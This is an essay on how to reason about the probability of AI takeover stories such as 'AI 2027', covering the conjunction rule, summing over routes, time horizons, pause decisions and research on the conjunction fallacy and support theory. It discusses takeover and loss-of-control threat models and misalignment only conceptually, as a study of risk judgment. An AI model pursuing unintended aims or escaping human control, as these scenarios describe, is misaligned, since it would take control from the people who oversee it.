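# Scenario vividness and the conjunction problem in AI takeover stories

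## What a takeover story claims and what its probability means

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The idea is old in science fiction, but researchers, company staff and legislators now discuss it as a real possibility. They often do so through scenarios, which are specific stories of how the future might go, with named steps in order. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a much-discussed example, with a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending. How much such a story should change a reader's belief in takeover depends on elementary probability, which is easy to forget when the story is good.

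Most takeover stories rely on two ideas, superintelligence and misalignment. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster and first author of *AI 2027*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing towards it (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old place. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour during training, so researchers could not tell from good training results which aim the agent had learned. The worry about takeover is roughly that a far more capable system, with access to things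 that matter, could have a similar mismatch.

Several terms related to "takeover" cover different outcomes. Some people who talk of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, since evidence for one is not evidence for the others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. According to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act applies the phrase "loss-of-control scenario" to an outcome far short of takeover, in which a model carries out a risky action its developer did not intend.

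Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use "takeover" broadly, for any case in which AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere, including cases where the AI then serves people well. A percentage attached to a term like this means little unless the reader knows which event the speaker meant.

### One story, any route, or a date

At a US House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army, and told his colleagues that the nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call (U.S. Congress, 2025). The probability of the film's story is the probability that every step happens as told, which is practically zero.

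In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is a different kind of claim because it has an outcome and a deadline but no particular plot. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, though one senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong.

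Two weeks later, Sanders and Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The definition doesn't specify a story or a date, so the probability relevant to the ban is that of takeover by any route. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

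These probabilities often differ by orders of magnitude without being inconsistent. To use invented numbers, a person could give one detailed scenario less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening exactly as written, takeover by 2030 a 3% chance, and takeover at any time this century a 20% chance.

### What each added step costs

By the conjunction rule, "A and B" is never more probable than A alone. The reason is simple enough: every future in which A and B both happen is already a future in which A happens. Each claim that must be true for the combined claim to be true is a conjunct. The chain rule gives the exact size of the combination:

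P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The term "P(B given A)" is a conditional probability, the probability of B supposing that A is true.

A hypothetical commuter oversleeps on 30% of mornings. When she oversleeps, she misses her train half the time. When both happen, she is late for work 80% of the time. The story "she overslept, missed the train and was late" therefore has probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 12%.

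The middle number has to be the conditional probability. If she never misses the train on other mornings, she misses it on 15% of mornings overall. Using 15% instead of 50% would give the story a probability of 3.6%, when the correct figure is 12%.

A longer version of the story adds that she overslept because her phone had died in the night. If that was the cause on a fifth of the mornings in question, the longer story has a probability of 2.4%. It explains more and sounds more like something that really happened, but it is only one-fifth as likely as the version without the phone.

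A detail that is nearly certain given the rest of a scenario barely lowers the scenario's probability, but small reductions compound. A scenario with twenty steps, each 90% likely given everything before it, has a probability of about 12%. With forty such steps, the probability falls to about 1.5%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions that must all hold for AI systems to actively escape human control: they must have the capabilities to undermine it, a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Takeover stories start from conditions like these and add details such as companies, months, a particular model and a particular mistake. Each added detail lowers the probability of that exact story but doesn't change the probability that the three conditions hold.

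### From one story to the whole outcome

The commuter can also be late in other ways. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a delay on any morning when she catches her train. She oversleeps, catches the train and is late on 1.5% of mornings (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1), and gets up on time but is late on another 7% (0.7 × 0.1). Adding these to the original 12% gives her a 20.5% total chance of being late.

Takeover works the same way:

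P(takeover) = P(story 1) + P(story 2) + P(story 3) + …

Adding the probabilities of all the stories that end in takeover gives the probability of takeover only if no two of the stories can both come true. If stories overlap, the sum counts the futures they share more than once. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives two basic rules: a disaster that needs several conditions is at most as probable as each condition, and a disaster that any one of several conditions is enough to cause is at least as probable as each of them.

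The probability of one story is only a lower bound on the probability of its outcome. Anyone who gives the commuter's story a 12% chance must give her at least a 12% chance of being late, and the true figure may be much higher. For a very detailed takeover scenario, the lower bound is so close to zero that it hardly constrains the probability of takeover. Critics therefore can't establish that takeover is improbable by showing that *AI 2027* will almost certainly not unfold as written, and advocates can't establish that it is probable by making one route easy to picture.

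Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, offer a compact example with two routes. Their steps are:

- p₁, the probability that "transformative AI", able to do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives within a set period;
- p₂, the probability that it takes over the key decisions, given that it arrives;
- p₃, the probability that it is misaligned, given a takeover;
- p₄, the probability that an AI which starts out well aligned cannot correct its aims when they later turn out to be flawed.

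Doom, which for them means extinction or permanent disempowerment, can come at once through misalignment or later through a failure of correction:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities in Growiec and Prettner's formula are 50%, the immediate route has a probability of 12.5% and the delayed one 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. A reader who had heard only the story of immediate misalignment would miss a third of the risk. In another of their illustrations, the AI is certain to arrive, takeover and misalignment each have a conditional probability of 30%, and failure of correction has 50%. The immediate route contributes 9% and the delayed one 10.5%, for a total of 19.5%. The totals are nearly equal, but in the second case the slower and less cinematic story accounts for more than half of the risk. Growiec and Prettner chose these values to show how the formula behaves, not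 as forecasts.

Nobody can write down every story and add up the probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki instead split the futures by a yes-or-no question, whether AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe. They then add the probability of a permanent existential outcome with such a catastrophe to the probability of that outcome without one. The two branches cover everything, including stories no one has thought of. The branch without a catastrophe is easy to forget because it holds undramatic cases, such as a gradual handover of decisions that people can never take back. Leaving it out of the total means assuming that its probability is zero.

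*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes many ways that humans could lose control of AI. The loss may involve one AI or many, be accidental or intentional, and result from humans ceding control or from AI systems undermining it. A written scenario usually covers only one combination of these possibilities.

### The date matters

A takeover that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2100, so the probability of a takeover by 2100 must be at least as high, and it can be much higher. If the chance were a constant 1% a year (an illustrative figure), the probability of a takeover would be just under 10% over ten years and about 53% over seventy-five.

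Real forecasts show the same effect. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates the probability that AGI, AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, will transform the economy by 2043. It multiplies the probabilities of seven events that would all have to occur and gets a result under 1%. The same method gives about 41% for 2100. These 2023 judgments concern AGI rather than takeover, but they show that calling an event "unlikely" conveys little without a year.

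It also matters which event a dated probability refers to. Kokotajlo told the senators he saw about a 50% chance that AI companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. That is one step in many takeover stories, so the figure should not be quoted as a 50% chance of takeover. Growiec and Prettner cite forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus, where forecasters put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with about three percentage points of that due to AI. This estimate specifies an outcome and a deadline, but it leaves out any takeover that most people survive.

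### Credences, stakes and the choice to pause

All these figures are credences, the probabilities that particular people give to claims. There are no past takeovers from which to calculate a frequency. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Axios puts his guess at 10–20%, while Growiec and Prettner list it as about 50%.

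Even rough credences must be consistent with each other. Someone who gives takeover a 5% chance and one particular takeover story a 10% chance has made a mistake, because the story can't be more likely than takeover itself. The conjunction rule is useful here because it lets us find such errors without knowing what AI will do.

What a person should do depends on both their credences and the stakes, meaning how good or bad they consider each possible outcome. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability under that choice. The usual measure of risk, loss times probability, is part of this calculation.

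Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, doubt that multiplying probability by loss works well for existential risks. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found bold claims that often lacked support. Their doubt has some merit, because if the imagined loss is large enough, almost any probability above zero yields an alarming product. The size of the loss still matters, but this difficulty is a reason to examine more closely where the probability came from.

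A pause is a deliberate halt to developing more capable AI, by one country or several together. Suppose a good future reached without a pause is worth 100 and a takeover is worth 0. A good future reached after a pause is worth somewhat less than 100 because its benefits come later. We ignore all other outcomes for now.

| Takeover risk without a pause | Takeover risk with a pause | Value of a good future after a pause | Expected value of continuing | Expected value of pausing |
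|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 95 | 90 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 4% | 90 | 90 | 86.4 |
| 10% | 8% | 95 | 90 | 87.4 |

Pausing comes out ahead in the top row. In the middle row, the credences are the same, but the person considers delay more harmful, perhaps because they give more weight to patients whom AI-assisted medicine would have reached too late, so continuing comes out ahead. In the bottom row, the stakes are the same as in the top row, but the person expects a pause to remove much less of the risk, so continuing comes out ahead again. The chance of takeover if development continues is 10% in all three rows, so debating only that figure leaves out the risk that would remain after a pause and the harm from waiting.

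Growiec and Prettner find something similar in a full economic model of what a benevolent planner would choose for humanity. If extra wealth eventually adds very little to human welfare, the planner may prefer to forgo transformative AI altogether when the risk of extinction cannot be reduced to zero. If welfare can rise without limit as people grow richer, the planner can rationally accept that risk.

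## Why adding detail can make a story seem more likely

Under the conjunction rule, "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone. Most people accept this as soon as someone explains it, but many of them still judge "A and B" more probable, an error called the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reported the experiments that made the fallacy famous.

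### The Linda problem

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman gave this description to 142 undergraduates and asked which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. The second answer got 85% of the votes. It can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. (The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has since used Linda to criticise *AI 2027*.)

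The researchers then tried hard to eliminate the error. They changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the combined claim more likely. They asked people which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% bet on the combined claim. Training in statistics helped somewhat. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. But when the two statements were part of a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the error, compared with 89% of undergraduates.

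The description causes the error, since people could apply the rule without it. When the researchers dropped it and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the combined claim as less likely than either of its parts.

### The forecasters and Poland

People who answer the Linda problem usually see both statements side by side, but someone who reads a story about the future has no shorter version to compare it with. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments comes much closer to the reader's situation.

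In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the U.S.-Soviet suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

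No forecaster contradicted himself, because nobody saw both questions. Tversky and Kahneman therefore call the result a conjunction "error" and keep "fallacy" for people who compare the two claims directly. Still, the two averages can't both be right. Either the first group's was too low or the second group's was too high, and the experiment doesn't show which.

The same thing happened with 245 students. Half of them judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and gave it 2.2% on average. The other half judged the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood, and gave it 3.1%. The professionals judged a third pair of forecasts, and the gap was smaller. They gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36% chance. Tversky and Kahneman guess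 that anyone who imagines such a fall will think of high prices without prompting. If so, adding a cause makes a story seem more likely most of all when readers would not have thought of that cause themselves.

The researchers acknowledge that they wrote all these questions to produce errors, so we can't tell from the results how often people overrate detailed forecasts in ordinary life.

### Resemblance and causes

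Tversky and Kahneman explain the Linda result by representativeness, meaning how well something matches a mental picture. Linda's description makes readers picture a certain kind of person, and they compare each statement with that picture. "Bank teller" matches it badly, but adding "feminist" improves the match because readers expect Linda to be one. Readers are asked which statement is more probable, but they already have a strong impression of which one fits better, and they base their answer on that.

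There is good evidence that people judge probability by resemblance. When a separate group of 88 students ranked the statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each class, 85% put the feminist first, the feminist bank teller second and the bank teller last. Across the statements, the average ranks for resemblance and for probability had a correlation of 0.98. An extra detail can therefore make a description seem more likely by improving the match, even though it can never raise the probability.

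The Poland question has no character sketch, so the explanation must be a bit different. The invasion gives the break in relations a cause. To test whether causes matter, the researchers asked 115 students whether a man drawn at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of these, 58% wrongly chose the second. For other students, they changed the question so that a different, unrelated man was over 55. This kept the probability of each fact the same but removed the link between them, and the error rate fell to 29%.

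It is easy to judge how likely a break in relations is if Russia invades Poland, and the answer is a fairly high number. It is harder to judge how likely it is that both will happen, because that also requires the probability of the invasion. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a causal link makes the combination seem more likely because the high conditional probability acts as an anchor and pulls the combined estimate up towards it. They don't think that people simply answer the easier question. In a version of the health survey that asked for percentages, students who made the error gave the combined claim 45% on average, while students who were asked the conditional question gave 59%.

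Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about Mr. P., a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. One group saw the statement that he had killed an employee, and 23% of them ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. Another group saw that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% of them ranked that above drug addiction.

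Each step added to a takeover story can make it easier to believe while making it less probable. "An AI company hears that a rival is ahead, cuts its safety testing from two months to one week, and loses control of its best model" is less probable than "An AI company loses control of its best model", but most people would find it easier to believe because each event makes the next one reasonable. The reader accepts each step as likely given the ones before it, but doesn't multiply those probabilities to get the probability of the whole story.

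Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but highly misleading as the main tool for judging probability. They also point out that scenario-writing favours outcomes that come about through a chain of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many separate and individually unlikely ways, such as a plan that fails. This bias could distort a forecast of AI takeover in either direction, because a story in which an AI's scheme succeeds and a story in which engineers find and fix each problem in time both follow a single plot.

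### What people might be doing instead

Other psychologists explain people's reasoning in these experiments quite differently, and their explanations have different implications for a long story.

Part of the trouble may be that "probable" can also mean "plausible" in everyday English. Dictionaries list "credible", as in a credible story, among the meanings of "likely". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that people who hear a long description of Linda reasonably assume that the experimenter wants them to use it. They don't need it if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, so they choose another meaning and judge how well each statement about her fits the description. When 18 students in Munich had to explain "probability" in the Linda problem to an imaginary foreigner, only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical.

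Hertwig and Gigerenzer instead described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of the 20 participants in one study broke the rule, and only 3 of 23 did in the next. When the researchers kept the 200 women but asked for the "probability" that Linda, picked from them at random, was a bank teller and the "probability" that she was a feminist bank teller, 16 of 24 participants broke it.

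This is strong evidence that wording matters, but I don't think the word "probable" can explain everything.

Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks. A question about percentages is hard to misread as one about plausibility, yet 65% of the students gave the combined group the higher figure. When the question was "how many of the 100 participants" instead, 25% did. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people who picture individual cases can see that one group lies inside the other.

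If Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right, a reader who calls a takeover story "quite likely" may mean only that it is coherent. The error occurs when someone treats the remark as a probability and uses it to make a decision. A question about frequencies would help separate the two meanings. Out of 1,000 futures that start from today, in how many does this whole story happen, and in how many does AI take over at all? The futures are imaginary, so the answers are still only degrees of belief, but few people would give a larger number for the whole story than for AI takeover in general.

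A related suggestion is that people misread "and". Tversky and Kahneman checked this with a question about the tennis champion Björn Borg. Of 93 people, 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" above "Borg will lose the first set". A different group of 56 students then marked which match results would fit each statement, and almost all interpreted the statements in the ordinary logical way. The argument over "and" still went on for decades, and Tentori and Crupi (2011) answered a later version of it in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*.

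#### Noise

Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, propose that people follow probability theory but make random mistakes along the way. In their model, a person estimates the probability of A by sampling episodes from memory and counting how many contain A. Each time, there is a small chance d of misreading the episode. The person correctly counts a share (1 − d) of the true cases and wrongly counts a share d of the rest, so the average estimate is:

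(1 − d) × P(A) + d × (1 − P(A)) = (1 − 2d) × P(A) + d

Noise pushes low probability estimates up and high ones down. If the noise were the same size for every claim, it could explain error rates only up to 50%. Costello and Watts therefore add that judging "A and B" takes two decisions, while judging A takes one, so there are more chances for error.

Suppose the true probability of a break in relations is 2%, and that of an invasion plus a break is 1%. With misreading rates of 5% for the single claim and 9% for the combined one, the values that best fitted one set of experiments, the average estimates are 6.8% and 9.8%. The less likely claim now looks more likely, even though no one relied on a stereotype or was persuaded by a plot.

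The model's simulated error rates had a correlation of 0.95 with those from an earlier experiment by other psychologists, in which the rates ranged from 7% to 84% depending on the claims. Costello and Watts also cite studies that representativeness has trouble explaining. People made the error just as often about the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets, for whom they had no stereotype. They also made it about pairs of unrelated claims, such as Linda being a feminist and another man playing jazz.

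The noise account implies that people will overrate almost any long, complicated and very unlikely sequence of events, whether or not it is well told. A detailed story in which AI turns out wonderfully would be overrated as much as a story of takeover. But a misreading rate of 5% means that average estimates never fall below 5%, and the typical estimates in Istanbul were under half of one per cent, so the forecasters' misreading rate would have to be far lower.

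#### Evidence and surprise

Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, suggest another possibility, which is that people judge confirmation (how much the evidence supports a claim) rather than probability. Suppose that before reading about Linda, you give her a 2% chance of being a bank teller and a 0.1% chance of being a feminist bank teller, and that afterwards you give these claims 1% and 0.5%. The description has halved the first probability and multiplied the second by five, so it counts against the first claim and supports the second, even though the second is still only half as likely. Crupi and colleagues agree that people who choose the second claim as more likely have made a mistake about probability, but the judgment of confirmation behind the mistake is sound.

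Researchers disagree about whether confirmation, the support that evidence gives a claim, helps explain the conjunction fallacy. Schupbach (2012), in *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?*, ran three experiments and concluded that confirmation had at best a weak influence on the error. Tentori and Crupi (2012), in *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation*, replied that his results did not undermine their view, and added new data. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) ran four studies that varied the probability of the added claim separately from the support for it, and the results consistently favoured confirmation as the explanation.

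On this account, stories that borrow from the news are the most likely to mislead. If a scenario mentions real chip shortages, company rivalries and safety incidents, readers will correctly notice that current evidence supports many of its details. They may then feel that the evidence supports the whole sequence, including the ending, for which there is very little evidence in the news. Details without such support should add much less to how likely the story seems.

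Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) go further in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, arguing that most of these answers are not mistakes. They argue that in ordinary life people expect to learn from what happens, and judge an outcome by how much it would surprise them. Hearing that Linda is a bank teller would make you rethink what sort of person she is more than hearing that she is a feminist bank teller. To test this, they rewrote the problem so that "Linda" was a record that a filter had returned by chance from a large database. Among 191 computer science students, 64% chose the combined claim in the ordinary version and 39% in the rewritten one.

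The experiment is interesting, but the conclusion is too strong. Ordinary probability theory has no difficulty with learning, because conditional probabilities describe how beliefs should change with new information. The conjunction rule applies to one person's credences at one moment, whatever that person expects to learn later. Maguire and colleagues reply to the obvious objection about bets by saying that people don't bet when others may know more than they do. But Tversky and Kahneman did offer 125 students a real $25 bet on the rolls of a die, where everyone had the same information. One sequence of colours was simply another with an extra roll at the front, so it could never win unless the shorter one won too. Even so, 65% bet on the longer one. (Hertwig and Gigerenzer think some of them may have misunderstood the game.)

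A long story seems to work on people by reducing their surprise. "AI will control the world's governments by 2035" is surprising on its own, but may not be after forty pages that lead up to it one small change at a time. Anyone deciding whether to support a pause needs the probability of each outcome, and a lack of surprise is a poor substitute for that.

### Burdensome details

The best-known application of this to futurism is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* (2007). Yudkowsky takes strange futures seriously and is a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone. He asks what the forecasters in Istanbul could have done better. They could not have compared the two claims, since each of them saw only one. He answers that they should have noticed the word "and", and been shocked to be asked to endorse two specific events at once.

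He suggests adding up how much each detail lowers a story's probability. One way is to count in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A claim with a 1 in 2 chance adds one bit, and another with a 1 in 16 chance adds four. Together they add five bits, which gives a probability of 1 in 32. As with the commuter's missed train, the second claim's probability has to be its probability given that the first is true.

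Yudkowsky says the forecasters should have cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. That is roughly right. Cutting the second group's estimate by a factor of 3.4 would only have made it equal to the first group's. If the first group's estimate was correct and an invasion of Poland accounted for half of all the ways relations might break down, the second group would have had to cut its estimate by a factor of nearly seven.

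Evidence for one claim in a story doesn't necessarily support the others. Yudkowsky describes a man who had fallen for a theory that universes replicate through black holes, and that they have evolved to make advanced civilisations manufacture those black holes. An argument that universes replicate supports only that claim, not the claims about black holes or civilisations. In *Burdensome Details*, he applies the same test to a story of nanotechnological war in which China refuses to abide by an arms-control agreement, asking "how do you know it will be China?" In an AI takeover story, good evidence that companies are racing would support the race, but the identity of the winner, the month and the nature of the fatal mistake would each need their own evidence.

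He also warns that learning to recognize the famous examples does not prevent the error. A recent test of Jev, an AI model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use instead of writing text, illustrates this. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave it the original conjunction problem 500 times, and it chose correctly every time. They then gave it an edited version, again about a person's occupation and membership of an activist group, and it chose wrongly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%. Over 30 further scenarios, it got 54% of 15,000 answers wrong. Jev may have met the original problem in its training data, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

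One reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a fair objection in the comments: people who tell detailed stories about the future usually mean "something like this will happen". *Frankenstein* has practically no chance of coming true as written, but it conveys the danger of reckless experiments to people who would get little from an abstract warning. For such a story, the probability of the general danger is the one that matters. The reader conceded that some people will mistake the fictional details for the claim itself.

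The other objection was that the forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland may have learned something from it, and so had good reason to give a higher figure. Perhaps an invasion was the most likely cause of a break in relations, and perhaps hardly anyone in the first group thought of it. In that case, the first group, which saw no story, would have made the worse mistake, because its estimate of 0.14% left out the most likely route.

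## How reading one story changes belief in the whole outcome

A reader can obey the conjunction rule and still be misled by a story. Suppose she gives AI takeover a 5% chance, then raises that to 15% after reading *AI 2027*. She gives the exact events of the scenario almost no chance, so her credences are consistent before and after. The Poland experiment measured how likely people found the story itself, whereas this reader has changed her estimate of takeover by any route after reading about one route.

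The most obvious possible explanation is vividness, meaning how concrete, detailed and easy to picture a description is. Psychologists have studied its effects mostly with elections, illnesses and football teams, and the results are more mixed than the usual warnings about vivid stories suggest.

### Imagining an outcome

For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did. The exercise contained no news about either candidate, so it gave participants no reason to expect one result over the other.

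In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had previously been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game. But the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's season record, which is odd if imagining success had made them more optimistic about the team.

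Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they imagined, and this made no difference. He concluded that people were using the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If he is right, a takeover story could raise belief in takeover even in a reader who doesn't follow the plot closely, because she has pictured the ending.

Other researchers found similar effects when people imagined things happening to themselves. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) summarises several of these studies. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later got the chance.

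Sherman and colleagues then tested how the difficulty of imagining an event affects how likely it seems. They had people imagine having the symptoms of a disease. When the symptoms were easy to picture, people thought they were more likely to catch the disease, but when the symptoms were hard to picture, the effort of imagining the disease made it seem less likely.

The bare claim that "AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future" is hard to picture, and someone who tries and fails may take the failure as a sign that it can't happen. That would be a mistake. An amateur chess player can't picture how a grandmaster will beat him, but he will still lose. A reader whose credence rises after a good scenario may therefore be correcting this mistake or making a new one, and the size of the rise doesn't show which.

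### Support theory

Amos Tversky, who ran the Linda experiments with Kahneman, later worked with Derek Koehler on a more general account, which they set out in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, written s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that a person brings to mind for it. When someone compares A with its alternative B, the judged probability is:

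P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking means replacing a general description of an event with a list of specific ways the event could happen. According to the theory, unpacking A usually increases s(A), because people think of more evidence for a list of specific possibilities than for a general description.

As an invented example, suppose a reader's support for "AI takeover" is 1 and for "no AI takeover" is 9. She judges the probability of takeover to be 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Now someone asks her instead about "takeover because a company loses control of a model, or because governments hand over too many decisions, or in some other way". If her support for the three parts is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the total is 2, and her answer rises to 2 / (2 + 9), or about 18%.

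Someone could also unpack the other side by spelling out that there might be no takeover because progress stalls, engineers fix the problems in time, governments step in, or for some other reason. Her support for "no takeover" might then double to 18. With "takeover" still packed, her answer falls to 1 / (1 + 18), or about 5%. With both sides unpacked, it returns to 10%. Her answer ranges from 5% to 18% depending on which side someone has described in detail, even though her knowledge stays the same.

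Doctors gave a group of diagnoses a higher total probability when some of them were named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average. With the long list, the total for the same possibilities (the three added conditions and "none of the above") was 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

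Perhaps some of the doctors with the short list had overlooked appendicitis, and the longer list reminded others of it. Redelmeier and colleagues ran another experiment in which forgetting was an unlikely explanation. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each about one of four outcomes.

| Outcome each group judged | Average probability |
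|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The patient can have only one of these outcomes, so the estimates should total 100%. Physicians already know that a patient might live for more or less than ten years, but drawing their attention to one possibility was enough to raise their estimate of it. Every group's average estimate was higher than the frequency in the medical literature.

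It would be natural to conclude that people overrate whatever they are asked about, but that isn't quite right. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students about the same patient, one group gave him a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay and the other gave him a 21% chance of dying during it. These add up to 99%. People went wrong when one specific possibility was up against several unnamed ones. (Even two-way judgments don't always add up so neatly. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, describe cases in which the total falls below 100%. One involved the obscure question of whether alcohol or petrol has the lower freezing point.)

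Unpacking can change decisions as well. Redelmeier and colleagues described a journalist with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did. The patient's symptoms and history were the same in both versions. A takeover scenario could similarly increase support for a pause without changing the facts about AI.

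Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasting, reports the same problem among political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After they had worked through detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave to the possible futures added up to more than 100%. Forecasters in his later research project could receive training in scenario development, which, according to Collins's *Better forecasting*, included making sure that all the options add up to 100%.

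A takeover story usually describes one route to takeover in detail and leaves out the alternative. It gives no characters, dates or turning points for a future in which people keep control of AI, although that future would be just as full of specific events.

### When examples lower an estimate

Unpacking an outcome into examples doesn't always raise estimates of its probability, so we can't simply subtract something from our credence after every story. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004), Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues varied how typical the listed examples were. Typical examples made no difference to people's estimates, and atypical ones lowered them. For instance, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", even though the two phrases cover the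 same deaths.

Sloman and colleagues explain that people interpret a description narrowly. Someone who hears "a disease" thinks of common fatal diseases, while someone who hears "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis" thinks mostly about those three instead of the common ones. On this account, atypical examples can also raise an estimate if they seem more likely than the examples they displace.

The same thing could easily happen with takeover. A reader who was vaguely worried about cyberattacks reads a story in which an AI builds an army of insect-sized drones. She finds the drones ridiculous and decides that takeover is less likely than she had thought. But her reasons for worrying about cyberattacks are as good as before. She has judged every route to takeover by one of them. A reader who becomes much more worried because the drones were so well described does the same.

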